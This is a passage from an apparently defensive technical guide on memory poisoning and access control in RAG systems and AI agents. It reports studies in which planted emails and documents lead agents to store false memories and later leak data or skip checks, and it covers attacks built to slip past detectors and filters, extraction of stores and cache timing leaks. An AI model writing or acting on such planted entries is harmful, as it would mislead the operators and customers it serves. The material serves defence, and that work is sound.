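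That figure applies only to the kind of attack the insurer tried. Nie and colleagues' reranker stopped most of the older attacks but almost no attempts at the one designed to get past it, so a tester who knows which defences are in place should supply some of the dummy passages.

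## Controlling what an agent may write to its memory

An agent with long-term memory writes some entries itself, so a planted entry can get in even if the operator has approved every document in its index. Suppose a repair firm emails an estimate to the insurer and falsely mentions in passing that the insurer has approved the firm for direct payment. The agent reads the email for a claims handler, summarises the estimate correctly and saves a note that the firm is approved. Three weeks later, another handler asks the agent to arrange payment on a different claim. The agent recalls its note and skips a check it would normally make.

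Security researchers call this memory poisoning. The agent writes the stored text itself, and the text may read like something it learned from its user, whereas in corpus poisoning the attacker's own text sits in the index, where staff can find it and trace it to a sender. Ordinary prompt injection misdirects an agent only while it is reading the hidden text, but a poisoned memory can cause harm when the email is no longer in the prompt.

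Early versions of the attack needed more access. AgentPoison (2024) required the attacker to be able to write to the store directly. MINJA, the attack in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (2025), needed only an ordinary user account on an agent whose users shared its memory. In most of the 2026 studies, the attacker has no account and only sends or publishes something that the victim's agent will read.

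### Multiplying the three stages

A planted entry does harm only if the agent writes it, recalls it in a later session and acts on it. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, measured all three stages. They added a reusable instruction to documents such as news articles, legal filings and code, each time trying to make the agent store a different false memory about its user. They then removed the document and gave the agent a new task. The table shows results from 100 cases in which the false memory called for a harmful action, such as leaking data or sabotaging work, and the new task was on a related subject. The last column comes from another 100 cases in which the new task was unrelated.

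| Model | Wrote the entry | Recalled it | Acted on it | Acted on it in an unrelated task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 83 | 81 | 66 | 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 79 | 78 | 65 | 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81 | 73 | 63 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65 | 63 | 60 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

Each rate counts only the cases that passed the stage before, so the rates multiply. For GPT-5.5:

$$0.790\times 0.987\times 0.833\approx 0.650$$

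The best-known figure from *Hidden in Memory*, that poisoned memories caused harmful actions in 60% to 89% of cases, covers only the last stage of the attack. The abstract on the ICML website presents it as a share of successful injections, but the paper's results show that it is a share of the poisoned entries that were in the agent's context.

Claude was much safer than the others because it seldom wrote the entry. It acted on all three entries it wrote, and on 60 of the 100 that the researchers placed in its memory. Choosing a model that seldom writes such entries therefore gives an operator little protection against those already in the store.

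The low numbers for unrelated tasks depend on how the agent recalls memories. In these tests, a separate model chose which memories were relevant. Similarity search recalled nearly every planted work instruction whatever the task, and the paper estimates that Gemini would then act on 27.5% of attacks in unrelated tasks. That estimate is probably much too high, because it takes the action rate from 12 entries that the separate model had judged relevant and applies it to all 66 that Gemini wrote. When the researchers put every memory in the prompt, Gemini acted on seven.

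The attack also works in commercial products. Pulipaka and colleagues took 25 attacks that had succeeded in the laboratory and tried them by hand in the companies' own web apps. ChatGPT and Claude each stored the false memory 24 times. This isn't an overall success rate, because the researchers tested only attacks already known to work.

### How a planted entry gets written

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) identifies four channels through which agents write to memory. An agent may save something in response to an instruction in a piece of text, or under a standing instruction from its developer to keep important information. It may also summarise a long session before dropping the details, or turn a finished task into a reusable procedure.

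They trace the risk to nine weaknesses. Two belong to language models, which don't reliably separate instructions from data or keep track of which source a statement came from. Two belong to the developer's prompts, which often give only a vague rule about what to save and don't tell the agent to leave untrusted sources out of its summaries. The other five are in the design of the system:

- Nothing checks an entry before the system stores it.
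- Text from every source shares one prompt.
- An outsider can trigger a summary by sending enough text.
- Nothing inspects a new procedure.
- An agent that refines its own procedures may build on a planted step.

To measure the effect, Dash and colleagues built a benchmark, MPBench, with 3,240 attacks of six kinds. They ran it on two agents, OpenClaw and HERMES, both using the model GPT-OSS-120B. In the table, "acted" means the agent wrote the entry and then followed it in a later session on a related subject. The "acted" rate is the product of the paper's two rates.

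| What the attacker plants | OpenClaw wrote | OpenClaw acted | HERMES wrote | HERMES acted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A direct command to remember something | 18% | 8% | 43% | 37% |
| A command that waits for the user to agree to something | 68% | 9% | 76% | 70% |
| A claim repeated until a summary keeps it | 45% | 5% | 85% | 59% |
| A false fact that looks worth saving | 8% | 0.5% | 65% | 27% |
| An invented record of a past success | 32% | 4% | 73% | 26% |
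| An extra step in a task that becomes a procedure | No such channel | – | 58% | 36% |

On average, about 5% of the attacks succeeded from start to finish on OpenClaw and about 43% on HERMES. Both agents ran the same model, so the difference comes from their design. HERMES saves things more readily and loads a copy of its memory into the prompt at the start of every session, while OpenClaw looks in its memory only when it decides to search. Dash and colleagues conclude that letting an agent write and recall memories freely helps it with long tasks but also makes it easier to poison. Their experiments measured only the effect on poisoning, and with a single model.

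Attackers can plant entries that look useful, so keeping only useful information doesn't solve the problem. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) tested a published filter that scores entries by their likely usefulness, and the filter let through 84% of planted ones. Many systems also extract a few facts from a conversation and reword them. *MemPoison* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack designed to survive that step, which succeeded up to 95% of the time.

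### Whether honest memories crowd out planted ones

An insurer's agent will normally have many legitimate memories before an attacker's email arrives. Devarangadi Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, found that such memories can make an attack much less likely to succeed. They tested an agent that answers questions about hospital patients from a memory shared by all staff. The attacker, an ordinary user, tried to make it confuse one patient's record with another's. When the memory was empty at the start, the attack succeeded 62% of the time with GPT-4o-mini and 53% with Llama 3.1 8B. With six legitimate memories already stored, two of them about the same patient, the rates fell to 7% and 0%.

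This result calls for caution, partly because the attack experiments used only one pair of patients and one question. There were 50 versions of the planted instruction, but the exact figure behind the 7% is 6.67%, which 50 trials can't produce. It would fit one success in 15 or two in 30. The agent also chose memories by counting the character changes needed to turn one text into another. That favoured honest entries, because the planted ones contained a second patient number that the question didn't. When the agent fetched ten memories instead of three, the attack's success rate rose from 6% to 38% with GPT-4o-mini and from 0% to 27% with Llama.

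Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) ran a more demanding test in *MemoryDojo*. They tested an agent based on GPT-5.6 Luna on series of office, travel, banking and messaging tasks, using five open-source memory systems. In the first task, they added one malicious instruction to something the agent read. They counted the runs in which the agent carried out the attacker's aim in at least one later session. For the "adapted" attack, an AI model revised the instruction to suit each memory system.

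| Memory system | Runs affected, standard attack | Runs affected, adapted attack | Runs affected after a long harmless history | Questions about that history answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 46% | 71% | 31% | 77% |
| Memora | 39% | 67% | 45% | 75% |
| Graphiti | 25% | 30% | 13% | 70% |
| Letta | 17% | 51% | 0% | 65% |
| Mem0 | 15% | 40% | 22% | 64% |

The last two columns come from longer runs that mixed all four kinds of task and began with about 48 harmless conversations. The share of later tasks affected was lower in every system than in the same runs without those conversations. Letta recalled the planted material in 8% of later sessions instead of 56%, and never acted on it. In Memora, 5.3% of later tasks were affected, but each run had about 21 later tasks, so the attack still worked at least once in 45% of runs.

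The table also gives some evidence of the trade-off that Dash and colleagues describe. A-MEM and Memora answered the most questions correctly and, in that test, also had the most affected runs. But five systems are too few to establish a rule, and Mem0 answered the fewest correctly without being the safest.

Genuine memories compete with planted ones mainly at recall. They do little to stop the agent from writing a false entry. Pulipaka and colleagues found that existing memories barely changed the write rate for most models. Genuine memories also help least on topics where the agent has few of them. The insurer's agent may have hundreds of notes about burst pipes and none about which repair firms are approved for direct payment.

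A planted entry can also lead to new ones, because an agent that follows a planted instruction may record what it did, and that record becomes a new memory supporting the same behaviour. With the adapted attack on A-MEM, 63% of the later sessions that recalled planted material recalled at least one of these new memories. Deleting the original entry would leave them in place, as with other derived memories.

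### Attempts by ordinary companies

Some businesses already try to plant memories in their customers' assistants. *Manipulating AI memory for profit*, a February 2026 post by Microsoft's security researchers, reports over 50 examples from 31 companies in 14 industries and calls the practice "AI Recommendation Poisoning". A typical example is a website button that offers to summarise the page with AI. Clicking it opens the visitor's assistant with a prefilled request to summarise the page and remember the company as a trusted source.

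The figures cover only attempts, not how often they succeeded. The aim was advertising rather than theft, but a claims handler who clicked such a button on a contractor's website could still leave the insurer's agent with a lasting preference for that contractor without anyone at the insurer knowing why.

### Letting only the user authorise a memory

The simplest defence is a rule that the agent may save only what its user asks it to save. Pulipaka and colleagues put an optimised version of this rule in the agent's instructions. They also tried marking each document as untrusted and reminding the agent not to form memories from it. The table shows how often agents stored false preferences and beliefs. In the two columns with a defence, the attacker had adapted the attack to it.

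| Model | No defence | Save only what the user asks for | Mark documents as untrusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 15.2% | 4.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 2.6% | 84.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2% | 25.2% | 67.4% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 64.6% | 3.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 0% | 0% |

The two defences ranked in opposite order on GPT-5.4 and Kimi, so an operator has to test its defence on the model it uses, and again when it changes models.

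The rule seemed to have little downside. The researchers sent 840 plain requests to remember something, half under this rule and half under a simpler one. The agents wrote something in all but one case, and 95% of the requests produced an entry with the right content. But none of the requests came with a document, so the test doesn't measure what the insurer would lose if its agent could no longer note a new repair date from an email without being asked. The researchers didn't measure any such loss for the untrusted markers either.

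The prefilled buttons that Microsoft found are a problem for this rule because the request to remember arrives as the user's own message. Asking the user to confirm each memory would solve this if the confirmation is clear. Dash and colleagues' second kind of attack is triggered when the user agrees to something, and HERMES wrote the planted entry in 76% of those cases. A handler who types "yes, go ahead" about a payment could be approving a memory without knowing it. The insurer should therefore show the exact wording and source of the proposed entry, with an approval button outside the chat.

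None of these studies tested such a screen with real users. The insurer could show it only for entries that change a payee, a contact or a procedure, so that handlers keep reading it.

Another option is to have a separate model write the memories, based only on the user's question and the agent's reply. The attacker's claim then has to appear in the reply to reach the memory. For false memories that called for harmful actions, this cut the write rate for GPT-5.5 from 91.5% to 46.5%. The choice of memory-writing model made a large difference. In a smaller test with GPT-5.5 as the agent, Claude Haiku 4.5 saved 11% of the planted entries and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite saved 53%.

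### Labelling sources and separating facts from instructions

A system can also record where each proposed entry came from and what kind of statement it is, and use both to decide whether to keep it. Torres and colleagues tested three versions of this idea in a defence called AM-Sentry. In the middle version, a language model scores each entry from 0 to 1 on four points, and a fixed formula combines the scores. The formula for risk is

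$$\text{risk}=\text{type}\times(1-\text{origin})$$

An instruction has a type score of 1, a workflow 0.7, contact information 0.1 and a fact 0. Something the user said has an origin score of 1, a client's email 0.5 and an untrusted email 0.2. The system calculates an entry's risk by multiplying its type score by one minus its origin score, and rejects the entry if the risk is 0.6 or more. An instruction in an untrusted email has a risk of 1 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.8, so the system rejects it.

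The formula lets some dangerous entries through. A workflow from the same sender scores 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 and passes. A new contact address scores only 0.08, although Torres and colleagues introduce their attack with the example of a false change of address. The note that the repair firm has approval for direct payment counts as a fact, so its risk is zero whoever sent it. The usefulness test wouldn't stop it either, because it weights future usefulness at 60% and trust at 40% and requires a total above 0.4. A very useful entry with no trust at all can score up to 0.6.

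The middle version predictably did poorly when Torres and colleagues sent planted emails and calendar invitations to five memory agents. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, it still admitted between 70% and 84% of the entries. The strictest version checks directly whether an entry could change the agent's behaviour, and also looks for contradictions and sensitive subjects. It admitted an average of 15% with GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but 77% with the small model Llama 3.1 8B.

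AM-Sentry can also screen entries when the agent recalls them, dropping those that are irrelevant, contradict trusted information or contain instructions from an untrusted source. When the strictest version was combined with this screen, fewer than 12% of attacks succeeded on the three stronger models and about 20% on Llama. Answers seem to get only slightly worse, scoring 0.01 to 0.04 lower on a scale from 0 to 1 for the one agent that the paper examines in detail. However, the tests used an invented five-day work week and attackers who knew nothing about the defence. Experience with other defences suggests that attackers who knew about it would succeed more often.

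Separating facts from instructions helps against crude attacks, but a false fact can do as much harm as a command and is harder to detect. When Torres and colleagues asked a GPT model to look for prompt injection, it detected 85% of payloads written as commands but only 6% of those written as polite statements.

Dash and colleagues tested four prompt-injection detectors and found a similar gap. The best of them, PromptArmor, caught 84% of the more obvious attacks but 43% of the disguised ones. It caught 68% of all attacks and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless texts. If ten of the insurer's next 10,000 emails contained planted memories, PromptArmor would flag about seven of them and about 100 harmless emails. That might be acceptable if a person could clear each false alarm in a few seconds. Retraining the detectors on memory attacks, or adapting them, brought little improvement.

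A document scanner in the study by Pulipaka and colleagues did far better, catching over 99.9% of attacks with no false alarms. This is probably because the test used 20 fixed templates, many of which openly told the model to update its memory or ignore its instructions. The result is little evidence of how the scanner would handle an email that merely mentions an approval.

### Weighting recall by trust

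A system that stores a trust score with each entry can prefer trusted entries at recall, but how much this helps depends on how the score is set. Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues set it partly with a language model and partly with checks on the agent's code and answers. With GPT-4o-mini, the system rejected all 23 proposed entries, so the agent remembered nothing. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it accepted 82 of 151 entries and gave all 82 a perfect score of 1, although at least 54 of them were planted.

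After that, filtering by trust at recall couldn't help, because the planted entries scored as highly as the legitimate ones. This happened even though the system could compare the agent's answers with an answer key, which a hospital would not have.

A better trust score would come from the mail and login records that the insurer uses to trace its documents. The software should attach the score before the agent reads the text, and give any summary the lowest score among its sources. A summary that combines a handler's note with the repair firm's email should be trusted no more than the email. Dash and colleagues recommend recording provenance when an entry is written and giving less weight to untrusted sources at recall, but they haven't tested either measure.

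### Expiry and later checks

Expiry limits how long a planted entry can do damage. In the longer runs by Yang and colleagues, the attacks affected fewer tasks over successive sessions in four of the five systems. In the fifth, Letta, which keeps some memories in every prompt, the share of tasks affected stayed at about 15% even after 30 sessions. An entry in that part of memory won't lose its effect by itself, so the operator has to set an expiry date for it.

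An expiry date doesn't prevent the first harmful use of a planted entry. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* points out that an attacker can plant an entry immediately before the victim asks a question. Copies of planted entries, like copies of legitimate ones, also have to inherit the expiry date of their source.

Another proposal with little testing behind it is to check entries after they are written. Dash and colleagues suggest comparing stored entries with what the agent has permission to do, such as which outside addresses it may contact. This could catch new attacks because it doesn't rely on recognising suspicious wording. Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues suggest a similar check for their hospital agent, which could use the hospital's database to verify any claim that a patient's record has moved.

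### What OWASP and the Spanish regulator ask for

OWASP, a nonprofit foundation that publishes widely used lists of software risks, lists memory and context poisoning as a separate risk in its *Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, published in December 2025. It advises operators to scan new entries before storing them, keep the memories of different users and tasks apart, and record where each entry came from. It also recommends giving low-trust entries less weight, expiring entries that nobody has verified, and preventing agents from treating their own output as trusted memory. The descendants that Yang and colleagues found are a good reason for that last precaution.

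The AEPD's guidance covers many of the same measures, including cleaning up long-term memory and limiting how agents may use each entry. Neither document is binding in itself, but an operator that ignored both would find it hard to show that it had met the GDPR's security duty.

The insurer can't meet that duty by scanning alone, because the note about direct payment contains no instruction and nothing that looks odd. It can limit the damage by deciding which facts the agent may never take from memory. If the agent has to look up approved firms and bank details in the payments system every time, the false note has no effect on who gets paid. This adds one lookup per payment, and the agent can still remember that a customer prefers email.

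## Limiting who can retrieve what

An insurer can be entitled to store a customer's complaint letter and still show it to the wrong person. A claims handler working on a burst-pipe claim from the customer's neighbour might ask how similar disputes ended, and the six chunks of the customer's letter could be the closest match in the store. Vector search ranks passages by how closely they resemble the question, regardless of who is asking.

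In *Securing the Agent*, Arceo and Narsing (2026) put 300 synthetic documents from finance, engineering and legal departments into one store with no access rule, then had each department's users ask about another's documents. Between 98% and 100% of the questions returned at least one passage that the user had no right to see, as would be expected from a search that was working normally. With a permission check on retrieval, no question returned such a passage. Both researchers work at Red Hat and were testing their own framework, but the result follows from the design.

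### Checking before the model reads

A model that has everything in its prompt, including rules about who may know what, can still break those rules. *GateMem* (2026) tests this with 91 invented histories in which many people share one assistant. In a hospital, for example, a relative may learn a patient's appointment times but not the lab results. GPT-5.4 received the whole history, the name of the person asking and the access policy. It broke the access rules in 10% of the medical tests, 13% of the education tests, 17% of the household tests and 34% of the office tests. These figures include cases where the model should have refused or redacted something but didn't, so actual leaks may be rarer.

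Much of the improper disclosure comes from indirect questions. In one test, a relative asked whether a patient was the one with the dermatology chart or the one with the chart for a sexually transmitted infection. One memory system labelled its answer as redacted but still named a chart.

Using a second model as gatekeeper doesn't solve the problem either. *ARBITER* (2025) reports 85% accuracy for a language model that enforces access by job role, and describes this as too low for real deployment. A database that checks a user's identity against a list avoids these errors if the list is correct.

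A permission check also protects against users who try to talk the assistant out of its rules. Arceo and Narsing sent 90 prompts of this kind. Without the check, 62% to 80% of them retrieved another department's data. With it, none did, because the forbidden passages never reached the model.

The check has to run on the insurer's server, since a user could alter a filter that runs in the app. An agent should also search with the permissions of the person it is working for. Arceo and Narsing warn that agents often use their own credentials, which may give access to far more files. They also note that passages from earlier in a conversation stay in the prompt, so the system needs to check permissions again at each turn.

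### Filtering before search, after search or by index

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) compares three ways to enforce permissions. A tenant here is a company or department that shares the system with others.

| Method | How it works | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter before or during search | The database considers only chunks whose tags match the user's permissions | The user gets a full set of results | A change of policy can mean retagging many chunks |
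| Filter after search | The database returns the nearest chunks, and other software removes the forbidden ones | Easy to add to an existing store | Too few results, and one failed filter exposes everything fetched |
| Separate index for each tenant | A search runs only in the user's own index | No search can cross the boundary | Shared documents need copies, and indexes multiply |

Suppose the insurer's store has 10,000 chunks and a handler may read 200 of them, or 2%. She asks a question, the search fetches the ten nearest chunks, and the filter removes those she may not read. If her chunks are no closer to the question than anyone else's, she is left with 0.2 chunks on average. The chance that she gets nothing at all is

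$$0.98^{10}\approx 0.82$$

or 82%. The search would have to fetch 500 chunks to leave her with ten on average. If the database filters first, it picks the ten nearest from her 200.

Arceo and Narsing measured this loss in a test where the search fetched five times as many chunks as it needed before filtering. With 100 chunks in the store, it found all of the correct top five. With 1,000 it found 10% of them, and with 50,000 only 0.2%. The share found is exactly inversely proportional to the store's size, which suggests an artificial set-up. A real handler mostly asks about her own cases, so her chunks would rank higher. But filtering after the search still loses results, and she might take an empty result to mean that no such document exists.

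A database advertised as supporting filtering may apply the filter only after it has searched its HNSW graph. The insurer can find out by creating a test user with access to 20 chunks and checking whether a request for ten chunks returns ten.

The evidence that late filtering leaks more is weaker than the evidence that it loses results. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of defences, calls late checks far riskier than early ones. It cites a test in which permission rules inside the database cut leaks between tenants from two in 1,000 queries to none, a difference that could be chance. The better argument is that if a late filter fails, nothing else keeps a forbidden chunk from reaching the model.

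Separate indexes give the strongest boundary but become unwieldy when access depends on several things at once. Five teams, four regions and three levels of sensitivity would need up to 60 indexes. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes a combination of methods: filtering by tags during the search, checking access again afterwards, and keeping the most restricted documents in a separate index. The insurer could do the same, with separate indexes for medical reports and fraud investigations.

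### When copied permissions go out of date

Filtering by tags relies on a copy of the permissions in the original file system. If a handler leaves the medical claims team at 9 a.m. and the index copies permissions at 2 a.m., the assistant will keep showing her medical files for 17 hours.

Tagging chunks by team requires much less retagging than tagging them by individual handler. If the tags name handlers, the insurer has to retag 48,000 chunks when one handler leaves a team with 8,000 letters. If the tags name teams, the software looks up a handler's current teams when she asks a question, so no chunk has to change when she leaves. Moving a letter from one team to another still means retagging its six chunks.

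A second check can catch access that someone has lost. Before the ten chosen passages enter the prompt, the software checks with the claims system whether this handler may still open each source document. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes newer designs that recheck permissions at this point, because ordinary access rules can hardly constrain a model that already has the text. The live check can't add documents the handler has just gained access to, since the first filter has already left them out, but this inconveniences the handler without leaking anything.

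Rules can also fail when the copies are current. In February 2026, Microsoft confirmed that Copilot Chat, its workplace assistant, had been summarising emails labelled confidential from users' own Drafts and Sent Items folders. Organisations had relied on those labels to keep the emails away from Copilot. Microsoft blamed a fault in its code and said that nobody had seen anything they weren't already authorised to see. On that account, the mailbox permissions worked but the extra rule about labels failed. An operator that relies on labels should therefore plant a labelled dummy document and regularly ask the assistant about it.

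### Extracting a store through questions

Someone with permission to search a store can try to copy it by asking many different questions and saving the passages that appear in the answers. According to *LeakDojo* (2026), the attacker needs no other access to the system and no knowledge of how it works. Researchers demonstrated the attack by hand in early 2024, and *Pirates of the RAG* (2024) automated it.

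*ALDEN* (Lyu, He and colleagues, 2026) describes the yields of earlier attacks as low. But *SNAPRAG* (Coşğun, 2026), the most recent study, tested an attack on five systems with active defences. It outperformed rival attacks on four of them, with extraction rates between 50.7% and 96.3%. It also needed up to 6.77 times fewer questions than earlier methods to extract half a store. These percentages don't transfer easily to other systems. *Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports that researchers use such different stores and settings that their results are hard to compare.

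Permissions limit what a user can extract. If a customer's account can search only the policy wordings and her own letter, she can extract nothing else, whatever she asks. An employee who may search 50,000 chunks is a harder case, because every retrieval is authorised. The insurer can cap the number of questions per hour and watch for accounts that search across unrelated claims. The AEPD recommends monitoring patterns over long periods, since each question may look harmless on its own. Having the model summarise passages before answering also helps somewhat. *Detecting RAG Extraction Attack via Dual-Path Runtime Integrity Game* (2026) cites a 2024 finding that this halved extraction, while reranking made almost no difference. However, a summary can still reveal that a customer is in dispute with her insurer.

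Agent memories can leak in the same way. *Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory* (2025) tested two agents based on GPT-4o, one for health records and one for online shopping, each with 200 stored user requests. With 30 prompts, an ordinary user obtained 50 of the stored requests from the health records agent and 26 from the shopping agent. Both agents kept all users' requests in one shared memory, so the experiment mainly measured leakage without separation between users. Agents that retrieved more memories per prompt also leaked more.

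### Inferring that a document exists

Sometimes a person can learn confidential information just by finding out that a document is in the store. If an insurer keeps an index of suspected fraud cases, a claimant who discovers that it contains his repair invoice learns that his claim is under suspicion, which is the main thing the insurer wanted to hide. Security researchers call this membership inference, and the Datenschutzkonferenz lists it among the attacks that operators of RAG systems must consider.

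*Riddle Me This! Stealthy Membership Inference for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Naseh, Peng and Suri, 2025) tests whether a document is in a retrieval store by asking the assistant 30 natural-sounding questions that it can answer only if it has the document. If the answers are consistently right, the document is probably there. The test cost less than $0.02 per document and, at a false-alarm rate of 1%, identified twice as many documents as earlier methods. That rate is good enough for checking one invoice but less useful for searching through many documents. Someone who tested 1,000 documents, ten of them in the store, would get about ten false alarms along with any true matches.

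Kulkarni, Koskela and Zumot (2026), in *Membership Inference Attacks for Retrieval Based In-Context Learning for Document Question Answering*, studied systems that retrieve worked examples for the model to follow. Their attacks still worked when the attacker had only a paraphrase. An ensemble defence, which combines several prompts, substantially reduced the leak from the stronger attack. Filtering before search is simpler where it applies, because a document excluded from the claimant's search can't affect his answers.

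### Leaks through shared caches

A cache can bypass all these checks. Suppose a handler with access to medical reports asks why the insurer refused a claim, and the system stores the answer. If a colleague without that access asks the same question, the cache returns the stored answer without searching, so the permission filter never runs. The insurer should store a list of source documents with each answer and return the answer only to people allowed to read all of them. It could also limit the cache to answers based on publicly available policy wordings.

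Saved model state leaks information more subtly, through response times. A supplier replies faster when it can reuse state cached from an earlier prompt, so if customers share a cache, one of them can send a guess and time the reply to learn whether someone else recently sent the same text.

Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested 17 API providers for prompt caching in September and October 2024. They detected caching at eight, and seven of those shared a cache among all their users. After the researchers reported their findings, at least five providers made changes.

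The separation can fail again when a company connects through an intermediary. Fahey (2026), in *CacheProbe*, tested OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks in November and December 2025. None of them shared caches between accounts when customers connected directly, but all three shared caches between customers who connected through OpenRouter. OpenRouter is a gateway that forwards requests from many customers using its own supplier accounts, so those customers looked like one organisation to each supplier.

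The extent of cache sharing between customers varied a lot by supplier. At Groq, every reply that reported its cache use showed a match with another customer's prompt. At OpenAI, 4.8% of requests showed one. At Fireworks, the evidence of sharing was an average speed-up of about 42 milliseconds. The sharing disappeared when customers gave OpenRouter their own supplier keys.

In these tests, the second prompt began with the first 95% of a 4,096-token prompt. The tests therefore show that customers shared a cache, but not that a stranger could reconstruct text they had never seen. Fahey argues that someone could recover a prompt by guessing it piece by piece, but did not test this.

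The insurer creates the same mixing if it sends every user's request through one supplier account. A customer typing in a chat box would struggle to exploit this because the insurer's instructions come before her text, but a developer who can send whole prompts has a better chance. The insurer should use its own supplier keys for any prompt that contains letters, and separate accounts for groups that mustn't learn about each other's work.

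### Keeping data to its purpose

Access permissions usually depend on a person's job, but under the GDPR the purpose of the retrieval also matters. The purpose limitation principle in Article 5(1)(b) requires an organisation to collect personal data for specified purposes and not use it in ways incompatible with them. Suppose a customer writes to an insurer asking it to reconsider her claim. An employee who handles complaints and also sells policies has a good reason to retrieve her letter when working on complaints, but not when selling policies.

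The Datenschutzkonferenz therefore wants operators to give staff a different role for each purpose and make sure the right role is active before anyone asks a question. It also recommends that the database separate tenants or functions, such as departments that work on different files. Operators should plan this when they prepare documents, because one file may serve two purposes. The insurer might separate a claims report from its medical annex before loading either.

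The regulators see an advantage in RAG because an operator can set permissions for individual users on a store, but not on what a model has learned. They accept that a store may hold even health data or criminal records if the store meets the legal requirements and nobody trains the model on that data.

They also see a threat to purpose limitation if the model links retrieved data to what it learned about the same person in training. Operators usually don't know what personal data their model contains, so they can't tell whether the combination fits the purpose.

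The risk is greatest for public figures, such as a local politician whose debts were in the newspapers. The assistant might call his claim doubtful without mentioning the debts. The Datenschutzkonferenz wants operators to look for effective measures at the design stage, and notes elsewhere that small models may memorise less personal data. The insurer can also run the same prompt several times each with the real name and an invented one. If the assessments differ between the two names, the model is drawing on something outside the file, either memorised information about the man or a bias about his name.

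### Dividing an agent's memory

An agent's memory raises the same questions, but they are harder to answer because the agent decides much of what is stored. The AEPD describes layouts ranging from a single repository for everything, from which the agent picks what to use, to memory that the operator divides by processing activity (such as complaints or marketing), then by case, then by user. The table shows these layouts for the insurer.

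| Layout | What the insurer gains | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| One shared repository | The agent can use anything it has learned, and nobody maintains duplicates | Only the agent's judgement keeps a complaint out of a sales call |
| Divided by activity | Marketing can't recall complaints | Customers repeat themselves, and cases within an activity can still mix |
| Divided by case as well | One customer's details stay out of another's claim | The agent can't easily learn from earlier cases |
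| Divided by user as well | A handler's preferences and notes affect only that handler's work | A colleague who takes over starts without them, and there are many small stores to manage |

The AEPD lists three harms from too little separation. The agent may use more data about a person than the task needs, pass data from one activity to outsiders involved in another, or bring in data about the employee using it. A password that someone supplied for one purpose might turn up during another task that needs one. All users can safely share some memory, such as the organisation's rules. The AEPD suggests keeping this apart from users' memories, so that one handler's habits don't influence decisions that should follow company policy.

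In *PiSAs* (2026), giving agents a partly shared memory instead of none raised the completeness of their work from 58.9% to 65.5% and halved the messages they exchanged. But the rate at which information became visible where it shouldn't also rose, from 11.0% to 36.5%, almost entirely through the shared store. With private memories, the rate was 10.1%. On a separate measure of inappropriate sharing, the partly shared design did slightly better than the private one, at 11.8% against 13.7%. Instructions to respect privacy didn't eliminate the leaks from the shared store.

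Separating companies' data doesn't limit what people or agents within each company can retrieve. In *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), semantic search returned entries from an agent's own tenant that were outside its permitted scope in 72 of 164 probes. In four of 28 cases, the search also failed to return entries that the agent was allowed to see.

If the insurer shares some memories, it has to decide what counts as private before the agent writes them. *Who Remembers What?* (2026) bases its privacy test on a survey in which people disagreed about which kinds of information were private. One customer may not mind every handler knowing about her illness, while another may want only the person dealing with his claim to know. It makes sense to keep memories about people private by default and share only those that an employee has approved.

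Isolating users' memories from one another does not prevent leaks through an agent's tools. In *Isolated but Exposed* (2026), a hostile outside tool obtained up to 80% of an agent's stored records despite this isolation, which controlled which memories the agent could read but not what it then sent out. An insurer's agent that books a plumber needs to send only an address and a time, so the insurer can restrict the booking tool to those two fields.

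## Keeping records that let a bad answer be traced and undone

An assistant will sometimes give a wrong answer even when everyone sees only what they are allowed to see. Suppose a customer reported a leak on 3 March, but a note in her claims file gives the date as 13 March. On 14 May, a claims handler asks the assistant whether she reported the leak in time. The assistant repeats the wrong date, and the handler refuses the claim. On 20 May, a colleague corrects the note without knowing about the refusal. When the customer complains in June, the insurer has to find out where the wrong date came from and which other decisions it affected.

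### What to record for each answer

An investigator needs to know what the model received on 14 May. In *Needle-in-RAG*, Cui and Liu (2026) log the ranked list of passages that the search fetched, the passages that went into the prompt and their positions in it, and the full prompt and output. The passages fetched and the passages used can differ, because a system may fetch ten and use only five. An agent also reads and writes memories, so its log needs to cover those too.

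| What to record | In this example |
|---|---|
| Time, user and role | 14 May, 10:12, handler 31, claims |
| Question | "Did she report the leak in time?" |
| Store version and search settings | Change 5,214, the embedding model's version, ten results |
| Passages fetched, with versions and scores | File note 7, version 1, 0.91, and nine others |
| Passages used | The first five |
| Memories read and written | Read her profile, version 3. Wrote "reported late" |
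| Model version and instructions | The supplier's dated model name, instructions version 8 |
| Output | "She reported the leak on 13 March, after the deadline" |

Lin and colleagues would give every memory entry a source, a list of who may read it, a record of how the system derived it and a version number. The log then needs to record only the entry's number and version. They also advise recording the origin of any reused model state, including the inputs and the model that produced it. A cached answer needs a similar link to the original answer.

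These records let the insurer reconstruct how the answer was produced, but it may not be able to generate the same answer again. A model can respond differently to an identical prompt, and the supplier may have withdrawn the model by June. The log therefore has to include the output itself.

### Keeping old versions of the store

Suppose an insurer's log records that the model used file note 7, but not which version, and a wrong date in the note is later corrected. An investigator then opens the note, finds the correct date and concludes that the model misread it. The insurer might then change the model's instructions and never look for other decisions based on the old date.

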